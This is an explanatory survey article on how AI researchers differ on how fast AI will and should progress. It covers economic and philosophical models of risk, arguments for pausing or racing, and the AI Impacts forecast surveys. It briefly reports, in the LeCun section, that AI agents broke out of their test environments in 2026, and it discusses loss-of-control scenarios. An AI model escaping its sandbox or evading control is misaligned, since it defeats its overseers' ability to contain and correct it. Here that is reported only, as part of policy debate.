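# AI researchers' attitudes to the pace of AI progress since 2023

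## The difference between expecting fast progress and wanting it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast the technology will advance and, separately, about how fast it should advance. The first question calls for a forecast, which events can prove right or wrong, while the answer to the second depends on what a person hopes and fears from the technology. Some of the people who expect the fastest progress want the work stopped, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known doubters of fast progress, objects to slowing it at all. People often confuse the two questions in public argument, and so mistake a scientist who predicts human-level machines within five years for an enthusiast, or one who doubts that prediction for an opponent of the industry.

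The argument is decades old, but it reached the public in 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and it released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, endorsed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, worry about machines as capable as people had until then been mostly confined to online forums such as LessWrong and a few philanthropic funders, but afterwards Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, publicly supported it. From that spring,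 researchers who gave opinions on pace were talking about a product on sale and a definite proposal to stop, so their answers are hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Four combinations of forecast and preference

Crossing the two questions gives four positions, and a prominent person holds each of them.

| | Nobody should hold progress back | Progress needs slowing or regulation |
|---|---|---|
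| **Progress will be fast** | Guillaume Verdon, physicist and co-founder of effective accelerationism | Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| **Progress will be slow or gradual** | Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner and founder of AMI Labs | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University |

Verdon, who used to work on quantum computing at Google, helped start a movement that wants unrestricted AI development, on the grounds that intelligent machines will let civilisation use more energy and spread beyond Earth. His preference for fast progress is better documented than his forecast, which has to be inferred from the camp he belongs to. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a forum post, divides the debate into boosters, doomers and realists, and describes boosters as believing that human-level AI is a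 real possibility within a few years. Fast progress also has quieter defenders, such as Matthew Barnett, who describes himself as an effective altruist, a member of the movement that tries to use evidence to find how to do the most good. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he disagrees with most of that movement about whether to accelerate AI, and complains that its members treat slowing down as a "sacred" value.

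Soares also expects fast progress but opposes it. In Martin Kaste's report for NPR, carried by KPBS (2025), Soares warns that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Others quoted in the report want to slow AI development because they think the methods that produced ChatGPT also made it harder to keep a system's aims in line with human interests.

LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, expects no sudden leap. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that, outside mathematics and software, today's systems reproduce knowledge humans have already gathered. He was responding to calls to control the pace of AI development, which followed warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.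 *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a July conference, says he considers large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, a dead end. He has a commercial stake in that judgement because his company, AMI Labs, is building a competing design.

LeCun has reasons besides the forecast for opposing a slowdown. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, he told *Fortune* that the environments were "leaky and horribly designed" and that the incidents were preventable (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He also accepts some rules. In Seoul, he said AI development is safer than building jet aircraft, provided it has proper safety standards.

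Marcus is about as sceptical of language models as LeCun but wants far more government involvement. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 interview, he argues that pure language models will never reach human-level generality unless developers combine them with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic. When a former lab employee said on television that humanity might be gone within five years, Marcus dismissed the scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026), but insisted that AI already causes harm. A week earlier, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he had repeated his call for a federal AI agency and accepted that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary. His case for these measures doesn't depend on human-level AI being close. Part of his complaint is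 that nobody can properly align the present models with human aims, as he said at a December 2025 summit covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

A person can also keep expecting fast progress but come to oppose it. Around 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later Soares's co-author, declared that the provisional meaning of life was to reach the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, "as fast as possible". Justen compares that passage with Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, in which he demanded that the world shut down AI development. Yudkowsky still believed that superhuman machines were possible, but after years of looking for a way to design a benevolent one and finding none that satisfied him, he had lost confidence that they would be kind.

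Commentators who divide the field into boosters, doomers and realists leave out one of the four combinations of views on speed and danger. Each pair of camps shares a view that the third rejects: boosters and doomers expect fast progress, doomers and realists take the risks seriously, and realists and boosters think extinction is a poor thing to worry about now. Marcus fits among the realists, but LeCun, who doubts both the speed and the danger, fits none of the three camps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) does include him, as a clear example of one doctrine, with Yudkowsky and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as clear examples of the other two, but it concedes that not every expert fits so well. People who expect little from AI, good or bad, have little reason to join the argument, so more researchers probably share LeCun's position than the public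 debate suggests.

Forecasts and preferences still affect each other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that broke down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found two speakers who concluded that the risk was not urgent because they expected a long timeline. Five set the risk aside because they thought climate change, nuclear weapons and other known threats outweighed it. Inferring low urgency from a long timeline is natural but not inevitable, since Marcus expects a long timeline and still wants regulation now.

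Answers about preferred pace are also hard to compare, because they depend on the pace each researcher expects. A researcher who expects a plateau and one who expects self-improving machines in two years may both say they would like "slower" progress but want very different things. Forecasts are similarly hard to interpret, because someone who thinks governments will step in may name a later year for that reason alone.

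### Terms for capability and for restraint

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The group changes quickly, so GPT-4, which was a frontier model in March 2023, stopped being one long ago.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and much of the apparent disagreement over timelines comes from people choosing different levels. The usual one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, but people use the term very loosely. According to R&D World, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already exists. His example was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. Huang and Marcus may be fairly close on what present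 systems can do, even though they sound like opposites on AGI.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The speed of this loop matters for what forecasters call takeoff, the passage from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In *AI speculation*, Ango puts takeoff on a separate axis from how near AGI is and from whether AI is good or bad for humanity. At the fast end of that axis, a self-improving system reaches superintelligence in days, weeks or months.

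Separating takeoff from timelines helps in placing people such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They reject a fast takeoff in the next few years but, as Kalish points out in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, do not necessarily deny that superintelligent models could exist one day. Other people expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world, so a short timeline alone is little guide to how much upheaval someone expects.

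A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. Forecasters can check their predictions against this measure because it puts models from different years on one scale.

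A slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping their growth. A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models, and a ban has no end date. Confusing these terms can easily misrepresent someone's position. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders promoted it online as a global pause on advanced AI development, but a summary that Marcus reproduced also listed a ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, with 20 years in prison for violators. Marcus didn't object to Sanders's message, but he opposed the bill because he read it as a permanent ban that the United States would impose alone.

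### Who counts as an AI researcher

AI researchers have no licence or register, so anyone who surveys them must first decide who counts as one. People who publish at the large machine-learning conferences are the easiest to find and count, because their names are public. Many of them work on narrow technical problems and may have given AGI little thought.

University academics overlap with that group but no longer represent the field as they once did. According to Justen, 71% of new AI PhDs now join industry and 20% stay in academia, whereas the split was roughly equal in 2011. He adds that many academics doubt AGI will arrive soon, and that people in industry see this as a sign that academics are out of touch. Company staff might expect AGI sooner because they use stronger models before the public does, or because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to apply for jobs building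 it. A single opinion survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the evidence about what AI company staff think comes from people who have left. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that employees there believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus rejects the prediction, but he thought Coxon's roughly three years at the two companies put him in a good position to report that the belief is common there, though presumably not universal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that month that many people building AI fear it could severely damage or destroy humanity, while most of the public sees it as a smarter search engine. These accounts are testimony and reporting, not surveys based on a sample.

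Safety specialists also differ from other AI researchers. Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025); "p(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the result as a disagreement that stems partly from how familiar experts are with the main ideas of AI safety, with two polarised camps that see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. A survey that recruits through safety workshops will probably find more alarm than one that recruits through a general conference. It is harder to tell whether exposure to these ideas causes the alarm, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

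Researchers who study AI's dangers form at least two communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky and to the influence of effective altruism. AI ethics grew out of work on bias and on harm to people now living. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, describes a community badly fractured by 2023 and cautions that researchers dispute even the names of the two groups. The pause letter made the disagreement public. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note that some of the most deeply felt criticism of the letter came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's risks to society but thought the letter dwelt on speculative ones. Their criticism did not mean that they wanted fast progress.

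### Where the labels come from

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a joke among friends on Twitter. In one of the first posts, dated 31 May 2022 and preserved by Know Your Meme, a founder wrote, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys". The next day an account called Beff Jezos described the movement as what happens "when ML engineers have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be gatekeepers of AI. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which offered what they called a physics-first view. The name combines effective altruism, which the founders opposed, with accelerationism, an older school of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Verdon was behind the Jezos account.

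The founding posts were written on behalf of engineers, but many of the movement's best-known supporters were investors and executives. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists among them the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. It describes e/acc as clearer about its adversaries, AI safety and effective altruism, than about its aims. According to Justen, fewer people have used the label since a peak in 2024, and technology investors and officials around the Trump administration have taken up the movement's hostility to regulation.

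"Doomer" was internet slang in the 2010s for people who despaired over climate change, resource depletion and other global problems. Supporters of e/acc began using it and "decel" as insults for anyone who wanted AI to progress more slowly. The two words were commonly paired after OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* presents as a clash between doomers and accelerationists. Earlier articles grouped people differently. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published within days of the pause letter, noted who had signed it and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separated people concerned with far-future risks from people alarmed by existing chatbots and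 deepfakes.

Few researchers call themselves accelerationists, but in its broad sense the word covers anyone who wants AI capabilities to grow as fast as possible or who opposes deliberately slowing them. That includes LeCun, even though he doubts that progress will be fast. Cautious researchers think capability growth should be slowed, paused or made conditional on safety. Soares and Marcus both hold a version of this view, though they have opposite expectations for the next few years.

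## The case for speed and the case for delay

The most common argument for speed is that AI might cure diseases that are killing people now and make everyone much richer. Each year of delay postpones those gains, and some people who could have been saved will die. Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), called such deaths "a form of murder". People who want to slow down often accept these premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still calls for slower growth in capabilities.

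Rapid AI progress could also kill people, perhaps everyone at once. Whether it would save lives on balance depends on the size of that risk and on how much a longer or richer life is worth. An economist and a philosopher have each tried to calculate the balance.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones of Stanford University asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. He published his model in a journal as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. The earlier working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with the choice of how many years, T, society should run an AI that speeds up the economy. Running it multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, but humanity survives with a probability of only e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction.

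How good life is at a given level of consumption, c, depends on a utility function that economists use widely:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is any other value

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and so how averse people are to gambling with what they have. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), utility rises without limit as people get richer, though more and more slowly. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people get.

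Jones then compares one more year of growth with one more year of risk. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase. Society should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6 today.

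Suppose that AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should then run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10 times a year's consumption, 10 being the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), consumption has to grow about 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years and carries a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, and consumption has to rise by only 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

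The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and society should switch the AI off at once for all three values of γ. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up". The model is therefore more useful for identifying which disagreements matter than for deciding what to do.

In a second version, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI and, if it survives, enjoys the benefits permanently. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without a medical benefit that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

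| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate multiplies the acceptable risk by six. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units, while the value of consumption has an upper limit. So greater wealth is a poor reason to risk extinction unless utility is close to logarithmic, and longer lives are a much better reason. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing because they imply that infinite consumption is worth any risk of extinction short of certainty.

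Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case with γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people also live longer.

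Jones leaves out two considerations that favour caution. Safety research could lower the risk, so waiting might be best even when the gamble is worth taking. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code and said that in the corrected version a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

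### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when superintelligence should be developed. He compares AI development to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He argues that doing nothing is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

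His first calculation assumes that people alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it now had a probability x of killing everyone, people would still have a longer expected life than if it were never launched, as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. This holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Jones gets 50% from the same kind of ratio in a simple case where lives double in length and the future is not discounted. Much of the difference between the two papers therefore comes from a guess about how much medicine would extend people's lives.

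"Now or never" is an unrealistic choice, however, and Bostrom's results are much less hasty once he allows for waiting. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of assumptions. These are the delays if superintelligence is ready to launch and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
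|---|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and each extra year of life is worth a little less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The middle column matters because some well-placed people think the risk is that high. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies move as fast as they can. His estimate isn't exactly comparable to the column's figure, since a disaster needn't kill everyone, but someone who accepted both his estimate and Bostrom's method could favor a delay of many years.

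Bostrom arrives at shorter delays when he adds another common argument for speed, that safety research needs capable models. Once a system exists, researchers can study it and test safety methods on it under controlled conditions, and use it to help with their own work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall" in the first weeks and months. He concludes that developers should often move quickly to AGI and then delay full deployment for months or a few years.

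Stopping at that point would be difficult because the rewards are greatest then and rivals are close behind. Bostrom thinks company leaders and policymakers may be freer to pause then than to slow development now, but he doesn't show that they will. Christiano also hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence, and he wants a pause before that stage.

The larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He leaves the effect on future generations for later work, which he says he may never do. For anyone who thinks extinction is terrible mainly because it would prevent all later lives, the calculation omits most of what matters. Bostrom also accepts that anti-ageing medicine developed without AGI could justify a delay of up to 50 years, because most people could then expect to live that long. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if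 AGI is still decades away.

### China, stockpiled chips and central control

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose slowing down because they think China would get the most powerful systems first if the United States stopped and China carried on. They consider that outcome worse than the risks of a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

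Roussel and colleagues reply with a game-theory model of two states, each of which can race or pause. In it, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would hurt both sides whoever caused it. If the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these cases, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. They concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited, though they think it is growing as governments and the public take the danger more seriously. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

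A more detailed model suggests that the fear of China is a good objection to slowing down alone but a weaker one to slowing down together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas spreading out of the leading country. If the leader halts, those ideas stop coming, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader therefore has more time than its lead suggests, but still not much, and rules that slow only its own companies can raise the risk for the world by letting the follower catch up at a dangerous moment. A pause by both countries benefits both, provided each can detect secret work in time to respond. In Gan's example, such an agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and is impossible from the start if monitoring costs twice as much. Gan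 took the inputs from a scenario and did not estimate them from data, so the exact months mean little.

Christiano goes further and sees the rivalry with China as a reason to wait. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarises his view that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while the Americans were still building it, and the Americans could then no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

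The overhang argument is that capabilities would jump after a pause instead of rising steadily. While companies are not training stronger models, they can keep buying chips, and researchers can keep finding better algorithms. Once training resumes, companies can use all the added chips and algorithms at once, and society will have had no practice with the models in between. Bostrom adds an extreme case, in which the pause lasts until a dangerous system can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control who has it.

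Gan (2026) illustrates the size of the effect in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, a lab that restarts after a year's pause works twice as fast as when it stopped. During that year, however, ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The lab also reaches each stage later than it would have without a pause, and so with more safety knowledge. A pause therefore looks worthwhile, but Gan explicitly assumes that training a stronger model is equally dangerous however fast the frontier moves. People who worry about an overhang believe that fast jumps are more dangerous than slow ones, so the calculation doesn't address their concern.

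A pause could also cover chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train any model, but notes that better data and algorithms would still bring progress. Christiano's pause would stop work on algorithms while chips continued to accumulate. An agreement meant to prevent an overhang would have to restrict both chips and algorithms.

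Other advocates of speed worry more about who would enforce a slowdown than about AI itself. They argue that stopping everyone from training powerful models would require someone with the power to monitor and punish everyone, and that governments seldom give up such power. A state with a monopoly on advanced AI could then, in their view, do more harm than many competing companies. Andreessen similarly defends free markets against central planning in his manifesto, and the founders of effective accelerationism criticized would-be gatekeepers in their first posts. Bostrom, who otherwise has little in common with them, also warns that enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. He adds that an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups.

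The best answer to this is that a few organisations already control frontier AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors' money, and thinks this is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He shares the accelerationists' suspicion of concentrated power but directs it at the companies. He sees regulation as the normal way for a society to decide which uses of a technology will be profitable. This is a stronger argument for ordinary rules than for a worldwide ban, which would need far more surveillance.

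### Why others want to wait

Amodei argues for slowing down because, he says, capabilities have grown drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and the work of preventing harm needs time to keep up. Christiano gives a reason to think this work is behind, since he believes no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Delay helps only if people can use the time to reduce the danger, and Amodei (2026) insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they can. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

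But safety research might catch up by getting more resources instead of more time. In Gan's second paper, a lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. If the lab shifts computing power from customers to safety early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. In a less dangerous version of the scenario, it falls from 25% to 14%. Also slowing capability research lowers these risks by less than one further percentage point for the same loss to customers. Slower research gives safety knowledge longer to build up, but it also keeps the world longer at each dangerous stage. A 51% chance of catastrophe is still high, and someone who believed the more pessimistic figures would probably want a much longer delay than the 12 months allowed in Gan's scenario.

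Recursive self-improvement worsens the shortage of time, because people may be unable to check one system before a stronger one replaces it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that unless companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years. In Gan's model, which borrows its timetable from Kokotajlo's organisation, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing top human scientists. The end of the process is the frightening part, because AI makes half of that progress in the last three months.

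Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo, doubts that the loop would run that far. An explosion driven by software alone would require AI to keep finding much better uses for a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, through many rounds of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years, and believes it is too early to pause.

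Advocates of delay also argue that a government can reverse an unnecessary slowdown, but nobody can undo extinction or a permanent loss of control. They conclude that someone who doesn't know which mistake is more likely should prefer the reversible one. Roussel and colleagues cite this irreversibility, along with the global scale of the damage, as a reason why losing control could harm a state more than winning the race could benefit it.

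Delay also does irreversible harm, since people die while it lasts. Bostrom also fears that a short pause could become a permanent ban. Finke addresses that problem, and finds that none of the nuclear, biological and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. He proposes founding a new organisation when the agreement begins, which would specify, after a fixed period, what would make further development safe. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Governments and experts would still have to agree on when AI had become safe enough, and Finke calls the best way of judging this an open problem.

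Finally, a company that wants to wait may be unable to, because its rivals will take its customers and investors if it holds back a model. Even executives who fear the technology therefore have reason to hurry, and only a rule that binds all companies can slow the field. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom". Karpf agrees with him about the incentives but is unwilling to let the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A national rule would relieve the pressure between companies in one country, but that country would still face the same pressure from foreign rivals, so the argument from competition returns to China and to whether states can verify an agreement.

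### The view that rapid change is not coming

Some researchers think both sides are arguing over a speed that present methods can't reach. LeCun has given two main technical reasons. In talks since 2023 he has pointed out that a language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that the answer is still correct is about 37% after 100 tokens and almost zero after 1,000. His other reason is that text contains only a small part of what a child learns by watching and handling things. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that would build an internal model of the world, predict the consequences of its actions in outline instead of word by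 word or pixel by pixel, and use those predictions to plan.

The formula is correct, but its assumption need not hold for models. A model that checks its work can notice a wrong step and go back, so its errors need not accumulate in that way. Training has also changed. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports a discussion among three researchers who tried to explain why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a right answer, had worked better than the industry expected a year earlier. One of them, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work on a computer within three to four years. LeCun's own exception for mathematics and software matters because AI research consists largely of both, and a self-improving loop would start there.

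The same conversation, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, also gives the doubters some support. Patel asked the three what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Charlie O'Neill suggested that further progress might need a fundamentally new method that existing AI could not invent. Beren Millidge thought AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world. O'Neill also described how a model starts to lose earlier abilities after hundreds of small updates, which makes it hard for AI to learn on the job as a person does.

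In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI would change society slowly even if the models had no flaws. They separate inventing new methods from turning them into useful products and from getting people and organisations to adopt those products, which they think is the slow part. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and courts to be slower still to trust a system whose mistakes can do serious harm. Society would then have time to adapt through ordinary regulation. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful models to a few holders, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

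AI companies, however, can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, therefore need not slow the loop that worries Kokotajlo, and it would delay the benefits more than the danger. Weaknesses in today's models are also poor evidence against that loop. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030.

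The debate over pace still matters to people who doubt that a rapid transformation is coming, unless they are nearly certain it isn't. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. According to Patel, the two agree that either figure is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

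## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers

Erdil, Kokotajlo and the others who argue publicly about the pace of AI progress are a small, self-selected group. The longest-running evidence on what less prominent researchers think comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace led all three surveys and kept the questions almost identical, so the answers can be compared over seven years.

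An older poll, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is often cited as a baseline. It surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance of such a machine by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts later used a more demanding definition of the same term, so the two sets of dates don't form a single trend.

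### Who received the survey

AI Impacts writes to authors individually instead of circulating a link, which tends to reach people who already care about the topic. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the first two rounds went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 people answered, about 21% of those contacted. In 2022, 738 answered, or 17%.

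The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was much larger. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 or an equivalent donation for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so the number of answers varies a good deal between results.

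AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. On 31 October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, that the 2024 results were "coming soon". That reply was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, still cited the 2023 figures. For now, the usable series ends in October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4.

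### The date for human-level machines

The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The surveys asked separately about full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

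| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2047 date comes from a calculation, though people often call it the median respondent's date. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. In one harmless example, AI Impacts first published the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

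The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that second interval. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 13-year shift. When Grace and colleagues compared the respondents who had received the same version of the question in both years, and trimmed the most extreme answers, the average predicted wait fell by about 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

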